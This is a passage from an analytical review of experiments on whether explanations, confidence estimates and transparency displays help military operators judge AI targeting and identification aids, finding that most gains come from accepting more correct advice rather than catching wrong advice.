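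Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross mention no wrong recommendations and report no rate at which people caught errors in the abstract or the project description, nor does Shereshevsky in the Carnegie essay, so we can't fill in the other columns for their study. They could test whether people prefer a human source to an AI by presenting the same strike under both names, even if the strike had no right answer. If every recommendation was sound, the false-alarm rate F is undefined, because participants had no wrong recommendation to approve. If some were unsound, we would learn more about the value of explanations from the approval rates for those than from the gap between the AI and the human officer.

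Planted errors would be less informative in the high-damage scenarios, where the finding is strongest. The decision to strike in those scenarios also depends on whether the civilian harm would be excessive, and no one can score an officer's judgment on that as right or wrong.

The researchers' best argument for an improvement is that people evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. If they did, approvals should rise when the three items of source data strongly support the strike and fall when the items are weak or irrelevant. Researchers could check this by giving some participants three items that do not support the strike. If approvals rose as much as they did with good data, the increase would be due to the presence of data rather than its content.

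### Evidence about the target or an account of the algorithm

Source data are one kind of explanation. They give the operator evidence that bears on whether the house really is a command post, but they do not explain the algorithm. An explanation of the algorithm tells the operator which inputs counted, how heavily, and what would have changed the result. Suppose a sergeant had picked out the house instead of the software. A photograph of armed guards at the door would be just as good a reason to believe it was a command post, but a note that the guards made up 40 per cent of the software's score would be meaningless.

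Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* points out that a black-box system may disclose its inputs and outputs while its internal operations remain inaccessible. An aid can therefore display source data without becoming less opaque. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says analysts and commanders should both understand how and why the model arrived at a target and its level of certainty, and corroborate the target with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. Sullivan likewise argues on legal grounds that a commander must know what information led to a recommendation and how the software weighed it, but source data can show only the information.

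Evidence about the target may well be more useful to the person deciding on a strike than an account of the algorithm, but the aid may already have used that evidence to flag the target. Suppose that one in five of the houses an aid examines is a command post, and that the aid is 16 times as likely to flag a command post as any other house. A flag multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so a flagged house has an 80 per cent chance of being a command post. The aid then displays an intercepted phone call that would, taken alone, multiply the odds by four. An operator who adds the call to the flag arrives at 16:1, or 94 per cent. That is correct if the call is independent of whatever led the aid to flag the house. If the aid flagged the house because of the call, the operator has counted the call twice, and the chance is still 80 per cent.

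Data that the aid has already used can still help an operator catch its mistakes, if the operator has relevant information that the aid lacks and time to apply it. For instance, an analyst may know that the phone changed hands last week. This is the most likely way for source data to improve discrimination.

The effect of an explanation also depends on which items the software displays. If it displays only the three that contributed most to its score, a wrong recommendation will come with three supporting items, just as a right one does, while contrary evidence, such as a report that a family has moved into the house, stays in the database. A commenter on Schneier's post who had worked with intelligence analysts raised the problem that people may see the inputs and still be unable to tell whether the system has withheld some. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) raises the related concern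 that AI-enabled workflows can determine which options reach a commander. Operators who see only favourable evidence would become readier to approve recommendations without getting any better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

The Israeli result also has a simpler interpretation, in which participants' opinions of the algorithm don't change. People who know little about a target except who recommended it give the recommender a lot of weight, and they give it less once they have three facts about the target. If this interpretation is right, the experiment shows the value of facts about a target but offers little support for heat maps, factor weights or other displays of an algorithm's workings. Testing it would require another group of participants who were told how the algorithm reached its recommendation but were given no new facts about the target.

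### Fewer refusals of lawful targets

Shereshevsky calls the work "a single study with clear limitations" and asks for research on when people rely on AI more or less. The same essay also contains a reason to be wary of reducing aversion, even if every target is genuine. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike everything. Shereshevsky and a co-author, Yuval Shany, argue that decision-support systems threaten this restraint by producing so many targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 in a day.

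Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. But at 50 recommendations a day, the hypothetical rise in approval from 55 to 70 per cent would mean seven or eight more strikes a day, each of which might be lawful and still kill civilians. If officers' reluctance to act on an AI's recommendations helps limit the number of strikes, an explanation that removes this reluctance could increase the destruction even if every target were correctly identified.

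## Telling operators why an aid errs, or how often

Source data concern a single target, but an armed force can also explain an aid in general terms, by telling operators before a mission what kind of mistake it makes and why. Or it can give them reliability information, such as how often the aid is right or a confidence estimate for the truck on the screen. Researchers have tested both approaches with aids for spotting soldiers and for telling friends from enemies. In the best-known experiment, explaining why the aid might err made people trust it more, whether or not that trust was warranted.

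### Camouflaged soldiers at Fort Sill

Around 2000, psychologists at Cameron University in Oklahoma and elsewhere ran a series of experiments with the US Army Research Laboratory, using photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the method. About half of the slides contained one soldier in camouflage, and each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second. The researchers told students that a computer routine had scanned the photograph for contrasts that suggested a person. The routine displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The student then took as long as they liked to answer and rated their confidence in the answer.

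*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) reports on 91 students who each viewed 226 slides. Some had no aid, and the others had one that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Students with an aid erred 27 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 13 per cent of the time when it was right, errors that Dzindolet calls misuse and disuse respectively. Someone who ignored the aid would have erred equally often in both cases, unless its mistakes fell on the harder slides, so the gap of 14 percentage points roughly measures the aid's influence.

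Dzindolet concludes that misuse (following wrong answers) was more prevalent than disuse (rejecting right ones) at every level of reliability. This is true of the rates, but not necessarily of the number of errors, because a good aid gives far more right answers than wrong ones. If the average rates held for students with the 90 per cent aid, they each made about 6 errors through misuse and 26 through disuse. They would have made only 23 errors in total by following the aid on every slide. With the 60 per cent aid, the same rates give about 24 errors through misuse and 18 through disuse. By these estimates, students needed to follow the best aid more often and the worst aid less often.

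Dzindolet and colleagues told students early on how accurate their aid was, but did not find that students relied more on the accurate aids than on the inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that feedback after every slide might have worked better than a figure at the start.

In other experiments in the series, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of experiments to timing, because only advice that comes first can replace a person's own looking. That is plausible, but these experiments also measured a single choice about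 payment, in which some students felt they ought to earn their reward themselves, whereas the others measured errors on individual slides.

When the researchers asked some of the students to predict how many errors the aid would make in 200 slides, the average answer was about 14, or 93 per cent accuracy, though the students had heard that the aid was imperfect. Students who expected advice from a previous participant predicted about 46 errors. An aid that is right 80 per cent of the time would make 40 errors, far more than the first group expected and slightly fewer than the second group did.

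### An explanation that restored trust

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies that followed up this disappointing result with Cameron students and the Fort Sill slides. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given that explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

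A contrast detector can report a soldier who isn't there because shade under a tree can have the outline of a person. Operators who haven't been told this may take the first obvious mistake as a sign that the software doesn't work. Knowing the reason can let them attribute the mistake to the shade and carry on as before.

Continuing to rely on an aid is reasonable if the aid is good, but knowing why it errs doesn't tell an operator how often it will err. Tree shade might fool one detector on 5 slides in 100 and another on 40, and the same explanation would be true of both. The students couldn't infer the frequency of errors from the reason, but they seem to have treated it as reassurance about the frequency. This looks like a change in readiness to accept (c) rather than in discrimination (d′). If so, the explanation would have prevented many errors by users of a good aid and caused many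 by users of a bad one.

Later work on automated driving supports the first half of the finding. In *The More You Know*, Kraus (2019) reports that trust fell temporarily when the automation malfunctioned or handed control back to the driver, and recovered during error-free driving. Telling people beforehand about the system and its potential limitations prevented the fall. Kraus recommends including such information in tutorials and displays. But the Australian cadets were right to stop trusting their labels, and a good explanation of why labels fail might have led them to keep trusting them.

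### Why "unknown" does not mean enemy

Reliability information should avoid this problem, because the operator then knows how often to expect errors. Researchers in Canada studied it with combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A soldier points a rifle-mounted device at a figure and sends a signal. If the figure carries a working transponder, the transponder replies and the device indicates a friend. If there is no reply, the device can indicate only "unknown".

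The figure may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder is broken or whose signal is blocked by dust. How often "unknown" means enemy depends on both the equipment and who is nearby. Suppose transponders reply for 80 per cent of friendly soldiers. The table compares two places with 100 people each.

| Place | Enemies | Friendly soldiers | Civilians | "Unknown" signals | Share of "unknowns" who are enemies |
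|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 40 | 60 | 0 | 52 | 77% |
| Village | 10 | 60 | 30 | 52 | 19% |

The device works equally well in both places and gives the same number of "unknown" signals. A soldier who learned on the front line to treat "unknown" as probably hostile would be wrong about four times out of five in the village.

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid's signal is. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without an aid, at more than one level of reliability, and the researchers told half of them the level. They measured reliance by how far the aid changed each person's response bias, meaning readiness to shoot. People who knew the reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately. They were more willing to act on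 the aid's "unknown" signal when it was a good sign of an enemy and less willing when it was a poor one.

This is a better result than the one from Fort Sill, where students also knew their aid's accuracy. The difference is probably because each Fort Sill student used an aid with only one level of accuracy, while the Canadian participants used more than one and could compare them. A soldier with a single device is more like the Fort Sill student. The Canadian experiment was also small, with 12 people in each group, and it showed that participants chose a better cut-off for shooting, not that they became better at telling which "unknown" figures were friends. An overall accuracy rate cannot help them tell, because it applies equally to every "unknown".

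Bryant (2009) summarizes this experiment and two related ones in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report on the Canadian defence research project. People's trust in the aids guided how they used them but was not necessarily well matched to the aids' reliability. In Wang and colleagues' data, people's reliance on the aid correlated with their trust in it but not with their belief about how reliable it was. So a trainer can't assume that soldiers who can recite the right percentage will act on it.

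In the last of the three experiments, *Beyond Identity* (2011), Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display the aid's reliability. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the reliability information was part of the identification display than when it appeared separately. With the aid's help, they also distinguished friends from enemies better when the display used a graphic that visibly degraded as reliability fell. The format may have mattered because a person aiming at a figure has little time to look elsewhere and interpret a number. The improvement in telling friends from enemies does not show that participants got better at recognizing the particular occasions when the aid was wrong.

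### Confidence in the particular case

Some displays show how sure the aid is about each target. In principle, this can improve discrimination by helping operators tell doubtful recommendations from safe ones. Two military experiments suggest that people may respond to these confidence estimates without making better decisions.

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, Spain (2009) had 115 people look for hidden enemy targets in simulated radar images. The aid's stated confidence was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, and Spain described the aid as either an expert or a novice system. The stated confidence influenced trust, compliance and detection, particularly when the images were poor. But people reported more targets that weren't there as the stated confidence rose, and when the aid was described as an expert.

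Some increase is to be expected, since anyone who gives more weight to a confident aid will also follow more of its confident mistakes. Responses to low ratings are more revealing. If an aid is right only a quarter of the time when it claims 25 per cent confidence, a person answering a yes-or-no question should do the opposite of what it advises. Spain found that trust was inappropriate when confidence was low, and suggests that people judged the ratings by rough analogy instead of working out what they implied. A display designer can't assume that "target present, 25 per cent" will make an operator think a target is probably absent.

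The second experiment, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual-reality headsets. They watched a figure walk towards them along a street from 50 or 75 metres away and decided from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy, while also watching the windows for civilians. The researchers mixed the two camouflage patterns to make some figures harder to identify. In one block of trials, the aid only drew a box around the figure. In the other two, it added an estimate of the threat, shown as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

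Gardony and colleagues had predicted that the estimates would improve accuracy and that the dots would work best. After excluding unreliable data, they had 29 soldiers and found little evidence that any display changed the overall error rate. (Case-by-case confidence also did not improve accuracy when operators assigned uninhabited vehicles to tasks.) The display seemed to change the kind of error instead. With only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, which the researchers attribute to training against friendly fire. For figures that started far away, this caution disappeared when the display included an estimate. The table shows the results for distant figures in unmixed camouflage.

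| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| Box and ten dots | 33% | 37% |

If half of these figures were enemies, the soldiers mistook about 10 per cent of the friendly ones for enemies with the box alone and 39 per cent with the bar. That would be a large increase in potential friendly fire, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 18 per cent could plausibly be anything from 6 to 34, and the interval printed for the 39 per cent does not include 39, probably because of a misprint. For figures that started nearer, the soldiers remained cautious with every display.

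Gardony and colleagues interpret the result as greater trust in the aid when the target is hard to see. Relying on the aid in that situation is sensible if its estimate is good. But the soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average. A brisk walker covers about 6 metres in that time, so when a figure started 75 metres away, many soldiers must have answered while the estimate was close to its least accurate. The display showed that the estimate was uncertain, and they could have waited for a better one, but the game awarded points, encouraged speed and included a small chance that the figure would shoot first. Soldiers in a firefight have stronger reasons not to wait.

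### From a general warning to a particular target

A general account of an aid's weaknesses can help an operator judge a particular target if it names a condition the operator can recognize on the spot. Suppose an aid makes 60 recommendations in open ground, of which 57 are right, and 40 under trees, of which 23 are right. An operator who knows only that the aid is right 80 per cent of the time overall has no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. If the operator also knows that the aid errs more often under trees, he or she can concentrate on those 40 recommendations, which include 17 of the 20 errors. Rejecting all 40 would discard 23 valid targets, so the knowledge is most useful when there is time for a second look or another sensor is available.

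The Fort Sill students could hardly use what they had learned about the aid to check individual answers. As in the earlier experiments, each slide was on the screen for less than a second, which left them little chance to go back and see whether the red circle referred to a soldier or a patch of shade. They could apply the knowledge only to the aid's answers in general, and they trusted all of them more. An analyst with a clear daytime video of a truck could make better use of such knowledge. But if an aid selects houses from phone records, a warning that phones change hands applies equally to every house on the list, and it helps only if the analyst can find out which phones have changed hands.

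Operators may find even a precise, true account of an aid's error hard to use. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports a study in which 24 people used a hand-held map of friendly positions while shooting at figures in a simulated environment. In a first experiment, the map and a rifle-mounted identification device each increased correct shots at enemies and reduced shots at friends. In the second, the researchers delayed the map by 10 seconds. Shots at friends rose significantly, hits on enemies did not fall significantly, and people became strongly inclined to shoot. This happened whether or not the researchers had told them about the delay.

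A friendly soldier walking at an ordinary pace might be 15 metres from the position on the map. To use the warning, participants had to treat every figure within about 15 metres of a marker as a possible friend, and work this out while deciding whether to shoot. They knew the cause of the error but not where the friend was now. Each participant did the task both with and without the warning, so those who did it without the warning first may already have noticed the delay, which would make the warning look less useful than it was. Still, the result suggests that the display should do the calculation, for instance by drawing a circle around each marker to show where the soldier could have gone since the last update.

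All of these aids were simulated, and researchers chose how often they would be right. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* explains that Jamieson and colleagues studied soldiers' reactions first because automated target detection for individual soldiers was not yet ready to deploy. Even in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, where 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds with an identification aid on their rifles, researchers set the aid's reliability at 100 and 60 per cent.

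Most of the experiments also predate the use of neural networks to recognize targets. These networks make it harder to tell operators why an aid errs or how often. A missing transponder reply has few possible causes, but a neural network may mistake a truck for a launcher because of some combination of angle, light and background that nobody has identified, so no one can warn the operator about it. Its overall accuracy is measured on particular images, and Gardony and colleagues note that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing environments that their training data do not fully represent. An aid that was right 90 per cent of the time on a test range may do much worse in a city its training data did not cover, and an operator who remembers the 90 per cent will then trust it too much.

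Showing reliability instead of reasons still attracts military interest. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue that explanations produced offline are poorly suited to time-critical work. Wilchek works for a US Army research centre. They propose measuring calibrated trust and displaying it in augmented-reality headsets, so that soldiers would not have to read a paragraph under fire. This would still require a reliability estimate that is accurate for the street the soldier is in, and the soldiers in virtual reality became less cautious about distant figures even though their display showed its uncertainty.

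## Showing an aid's reasoning in the control of uninhabited vehicles

Participants in the last section's experiments learned why or how often their aid erred, but this helped them little in checking a particular answer. An aid can also show its reasoning for each recommendation, so that the operator can check it for mistakes. Psychologists have tested this most thoroughly in the control of uninhabited vehicles (aircraft, boats and ground vehicles with nobody aboard), and their results are the strongest evidence that explanations help. Operators who see the reasoning usually become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. In most of the experiments, however, they improve by accepting more of the right ones, and they still accept the wrong ones about as often as before.

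### Three levels of transparency

Many of the displays follow the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Situation awareness is the human-factors term for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. The model has three levels of transparency, one to support each of these. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the levels as what the aid is trying to do, why it does it, and what should happen. The table applies them to an aid that has flagged a truck.

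| Level | What the display shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aid's goal and its proposal | "Searching for rocket launchers. Proposed target: this truck" |
| 2 | The reasons for the proposal | "Raised rail. Parked at an earlier launch site" |
| 3 | What the aid expects, and how sure it is | "Likely to leave within 10 minutes. Chance that it is a launcher: 80%" |

Experiments usually add each level to the ones before it, so a good result for "high transparency" doesn't show which item on the screen was responsible. Level 3 also includes the aid's uncertainty, which is information about its reliability rather than its reasoning. Because researchers interpret the levels differently, two displays labeled level 3 may have little in common.

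### Choosing between two vehicles

Psychologists at the University of Western Australia developed their task in consultation with Australian Defence. On each mission, the operator sees a map with two vehicles and an area to search. Each vehicle has scores for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it will use, and lower scores are better. The three scores have different weights on each mission, such as 80, 10 and 10 per cent. The map also shows rain, traffic and other conditions, which change a vehicle's scores if they are on its route. An aid called the Recommender makes these calculations and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The operator either accepts it or switches to the other vehicle, Plan B.

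Suppose that arriving quickly carries 80 per cent of the weight. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 25, but a storm on vehicle 1's route adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. A Recommender that overlooks the storm will propose vehicle 1. With low transparency, the operator sees this proposal and how much weight the Recommender gave each score. High transparency adds bar graphs of the scores it calculated, with a symbol for each condition it took into account and the amount that condition added or subtracted. The operator can then notice that vehicle 1's bar shows 20 and has no storm symbol above it. The storm is on the map with either display, so high transparency adds no evidence about the mission but makes the Recommender's mistake easier to find.

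Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 100 missions with each display. The students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and learned afterwards whether they and the Recommender had been right. The Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. In some of its correct recommendations, it still made an error too small to change the answer, so that students could not simply reject its advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

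| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

(One table in the paper has the two acceptance rates the wrong way round. The figures here agree with its text and its more detailed table.)

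This is a real improvement in judgment. Out of 100 recommendations, students accepted nearly 4 more of the 75 right ones and still accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong ones. But their cut-off for accepting advice, c, also moved further towards agreeing. If it had stayed where it was, the same gain in discrimination would have lowered their acceptance of wrong advice from 28 to about 23 per cent.

The finding about wrong advice is also more reliable than most, because each student saw 25 wrong recommendations with each display. Even if we cautiously assume that a student's rejection rates with the two displays are unrelated, the difference between the displays has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a large improvement in catching errors is unlikely.

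In practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time, so they were already better than the aid. With the aid and low transparency they were right on about 82 per cent of missions, and with high transparency on about 86. On these figures, advice without much explanation saved the students a couple of seconds per mission but didn't make them more accurate. (The comparison is rough, because the practice missions were few and came first.)

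### Adding the aid's confidence

About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence, and both figures were accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that "somewhat confident" would prompt people to study the graphs more carefully, so that the labels and graphs would help more together than separately.

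Students paid attention to the labels. When the label showed high confidence, they accepted 91 per cent of the Recommender's right advice and rejected 64 per cent of its wrong advice. When it showed only some confidence, the figures were 87 and 74 per cent. Students were less ready to accept advice with the lower-confidence label (c was −0.23, compared with −0.53), but their ability to tell right advice from wrong was almost the same (d′ was 1.87, compared with 1.80). Of every 100 recommendations, 25 were wrong, and students accepted about 7 of these with or without labels. The labels didn't make the graphs any more useful either.

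Pilots did benefit from confidence information in an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on ice forming on aircraft. The low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. Rejecting all low-confidence advice fails when it is right 60 per cent of the time.

### Better aids and higher stakes

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Everyone saw the scores it had calculated, and half also saw which conditions it had taken into account. Participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Accepting its advice counted as a hit only if they also judged the information's accuracy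 correctly.

People had fewer hits with the poor aid than with the good one when the display was less detailed, but this difference disappeared with the fuller display. Seeing the reasoning evidently helped people use the poor aid's good advice, whereas the Australian cadets had stopped trusting their labels altogether.

The fuller display gave no such protection against the good aid's mistakes. People rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the less detailed one. With the poor aid and the fuller display, they rejected 76 per cent. The difference between 76 and 65 could be partly chance, since nobody using the good aid saw more than 12 wrong recommendations, and the interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant (p = 0.12). Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people look less closely at an aid's reasoning when the aid is nearly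 always right. They didn't track eye movements, so they can't rule out that people looked at the reasoning but failed to understand it.

A more reliable aid is still preferable. At these rejection rates, operators would approve three or four wrong recommendations if the aid made 10 in 100, and about eight if it made 35. But an armed force will want to field an aid that is seldom wrong, and showing the reasoning did least to help operators catch errors with that kind of aid.

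In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) put more money at stake on some missions and let people verify the aid's advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. On high-risk missions, people used the calculator more and rejected more wrong advice. Greater transparency made them use it less without making their decisions more accurate, and removed the extra time they would otherwise have taken over risky decisions.

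Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved people time and effort. That is reasonable if the display shows everything that can go wrong. In targeting, it would be worrying, because an operator who reads the aid's reasons instead of checking another source will miss any error that the reasons don't reveal.

### Twelve seconds to decide

Operators under fire or with a moving target may have no time to study a graph. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether transparency makes up for the lack of time. In the vehicle task, people used an aid with low or high transparency and decided after either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter time made them less accurate in their use of the aid and increased the workload they reported. High transparency made them more accurate, and they rated the aid as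 more trustworthy and usable. But high transparency did not reduce the harm from the shorter time.

The table shows, with invented figures, what "did not reduce" means here.

| Display | Correct with 25 seconds | Correct with 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 82% | 74% |
| High transparency, if it cancelled the harm | 86% | 86% |
| High transparency, if it did not | 86% | 78% |

The experiment's result resembles the last row. Hurried operators do better with the reasons than without them, but hurrying worsens their performance by as much as it does for operators who don't see the reasons. A commander therefore can't assume that a clearer display makes it safe to halve the time for each decision. In the last row, hurried operators with reasons do worse than unhurried operators without them. Whether this happens in practice depends on the display and the deadline.

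The students in the 2024 experiment had up to 25 seconds and took 10 to 12 on average for a correct decision, so a 12-second limit isn't extreme and probably interferes mainly with the harder missions. To check the graph, an operator has to find each condition on a vehicle's route, look for its symbol above the right bar and compare the numbers, sometimes for three conditions. An operator who skips this still sees a green border around the bar of whichever vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score. When the Recommender is wrong, some of those borders may be around the wrong bar. The display can therefore reveal an error to an operator who works through it, but it can also make that error look well supported to one who only glances.

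Here too, the gain came mostly from people accepting correct advice. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the transparent display in the time-pressure experiment also made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender.

### Letting operators choose, and removing the recommendation

If people overlook an aid's errors because they don't read its reasons, they might read the reasons more carefully after asking for them. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80 per cent of the time. In one block of missions, students could choose high or low transparency for each mission. They chose high transparency on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment (73 students) and 43 per cent in the second (88 students). About a quarter of the students in the second experiment never chose it,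 although it carried no penalty and took no time to load.

Students chose it more often for missions they had rated difficult, but hardly more often for those with more money at stake (40 per cent against 37). This would be a poor habit in targeting, where a case can look easy and still put many lives at risk. Students were no more accurate when they could choose than when either display was fixed.

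The first experiment also produced something close to the persuasive pattern. When the researchers fixed the display, high transparency raised acceptance of right advice from 88 to 92 per cent, but d′ did not improve significantly and c moved from −0.30 to −0.48. Students rejected wrong advice most often with low transparency, though the differences could be due to chance. The researchers had mixed the two displays at random within a block, which may have kept students from learning how to use the fuller one. In the second experiment, each display had its own block. In the first block, d′ did not differ between students using the two displays, but in the third and last block it was higher for those with high transparency, so people seem to need practice before the graphs help them.

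Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments. On average, high transparency raised d′, shortened decisions, and increased both trust and the bias towards agreeing with the aid. The rise in d′ came from operators accepting right advice more often; their rejection of wrong advice did not change significantly. Transparency had raised d′ in all four earlier experiments in the pool, so the pool can't include an experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and others in which transparency lowered both d′ and the rejection of wrong advice. The average benefit across all experiments of this kind is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the pooled figure. In its summary of *Adaptable Automation Transparency* for practitioners, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society says only that transparency "improves human accuracy of automation use", which a buyer of targeting software could easily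 take to mean that operators catch more errors.

A more radical remedy is to show an aid's reasoning without its recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students complete 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Some students saw no graphs, some saw the scores the system had calculated, and some also saw how it had reached them. Of the recommendations, 82.5 per cent were right.

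Students chose the right vehicle 89 per cent of the time with recommendations and 85 per cent without. Among students who had graphs, the figures were 91 per cent with recommendations and 86 per cent without. Students with both graphs and recommendations therefore did better than the recommendations alone or students with only graphs, which is the hoped-for result when a person checks an aid.

Students were slightly better at noticing inaccurate information without a recommendation (94 per cent against 93), so the recommendation may have made them a little less careful. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the graphs improved choices only alongside a recommendation, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The graphs' effect was significant with recommendations and not significant without them, but the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.28).

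### Convoys and unnecessary detours

The US Army's experiments are the best evidence that showing an aid's reasoning can help people reject bad advice. Wright and colleagues had students guide a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one uninhabited aircraft and one uninhabited ground vehicle. On each of three missions, an aid called RoboLeader proposed six detours, two of which were unnecessary. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, and command reported by message whether a hazard was real or had cleared. The students had enough information to judge every proposal themselves, but they could easily lose track of it because they were also answering messages and watching for armed civilians.

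In the first experiment, 60 students each saw one of three kinds of message. The shortest only recommended a change of route. The next added the reason, such as dense fog. The longest also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. The values of d′ and c in the table follow from the average numbers of errors.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong detours accepted (of 6) | Right detours refused (of 12) | d′ | c |
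|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 3.25 | 0.80 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Proposal and reason | 1.14 | 1.05 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Proposal, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.80 | 1.6 | −0.7 |

When given a reason, students accepted about a fifth of the wrong detours, compared with more than half without one, and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. From the words "dense fog", students knew which hazard to look up, and they could reject the detour if command had said that the fog had cleared. This single comparison was much simpler than checking several bars against a map. There was also more room for improvement than in the vehicle task, where students already rejected more than 70 per cent of wrong advice without the full display.

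Showing the report's age undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity, which students resolved by deferring to RoboLeader. Age alone doesn't establish whether an hour-old report of fog is still true. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured the students' errors and not their reasons for them, and each group had only about 20 people.

In the second experiment, students also received information about hazards on the proposed detour. The reason now had little effect on complacency, which Wright and colleagues use to mean accepting the aid's proposals without enough scrutiny, and differences between individuals mattered more. Adding the report's age to the reason again seemed to make people more complacent. A reason may therefore help most when the operator knows little else about the situation, and adding true information to it can increase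 complacency.

The students' opinions of the displays were a poor guide to which worked best. In the first experiment, those who saw the reason alone made the fewest errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest average ratings for both trust and usability. An armed force that chose between these displays by its operators' preferences would probably choose one that led to more errors.

### What a faster decision means

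Wright and colleagues expected that showing people the aid's reasons would slow them down by giving them more to think about, and planned to treat quick answers as a sign of complacency. In the first experiment, students who saw a reason with the proposal took an average of 2.8 seconds to choose a route after acknowledging the message, while students who saw only the proposal took 3.5 seconds. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). If it is real, the students who saw a reason may have deliberated less, or the reason may have made the task easier.

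Error rates help to show whether faster decisions came from an easier task or from less deliberation. Students who saw a reason were faster and accepted fewer wrong detours, so the task had probably become easier. In the second experiment, decisions were faster but performance was worse when the display included the age of the report, which looks more like a lack of deliberation.

The vehicle experiments are harder to interpret. In the 2024 experiment, high transparency made correct decisions a second faster, but about four fifths of those decisions were acceptances of right advice. People would accept right advice sooner whether they were checking the graphs efficiently or had stopped checking, so decision times on wrong recommendations would be more informative. People should reject wrong advice faster and more often if the display makes checking easier, but accept it faster if the display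 makes checking seem unnecessary. Operators used the calculator less in the experiment by Loft and colleagues, which suggests that the display makes checking seem unnecessary at least sometimes.

### From vehicles to targets

Results from other kinds of work are mixed but mostly favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, about half of them military. Transparency looked most promising when people responded to an aid's proposals or supervised it and could step in. Only two experiments found that it increased mental workload. In one experiment on proposals, people accepted more correct advice and rejected more incorrect advice as transparency increased, so the Western Australian pattern is common but doesn't always occur.

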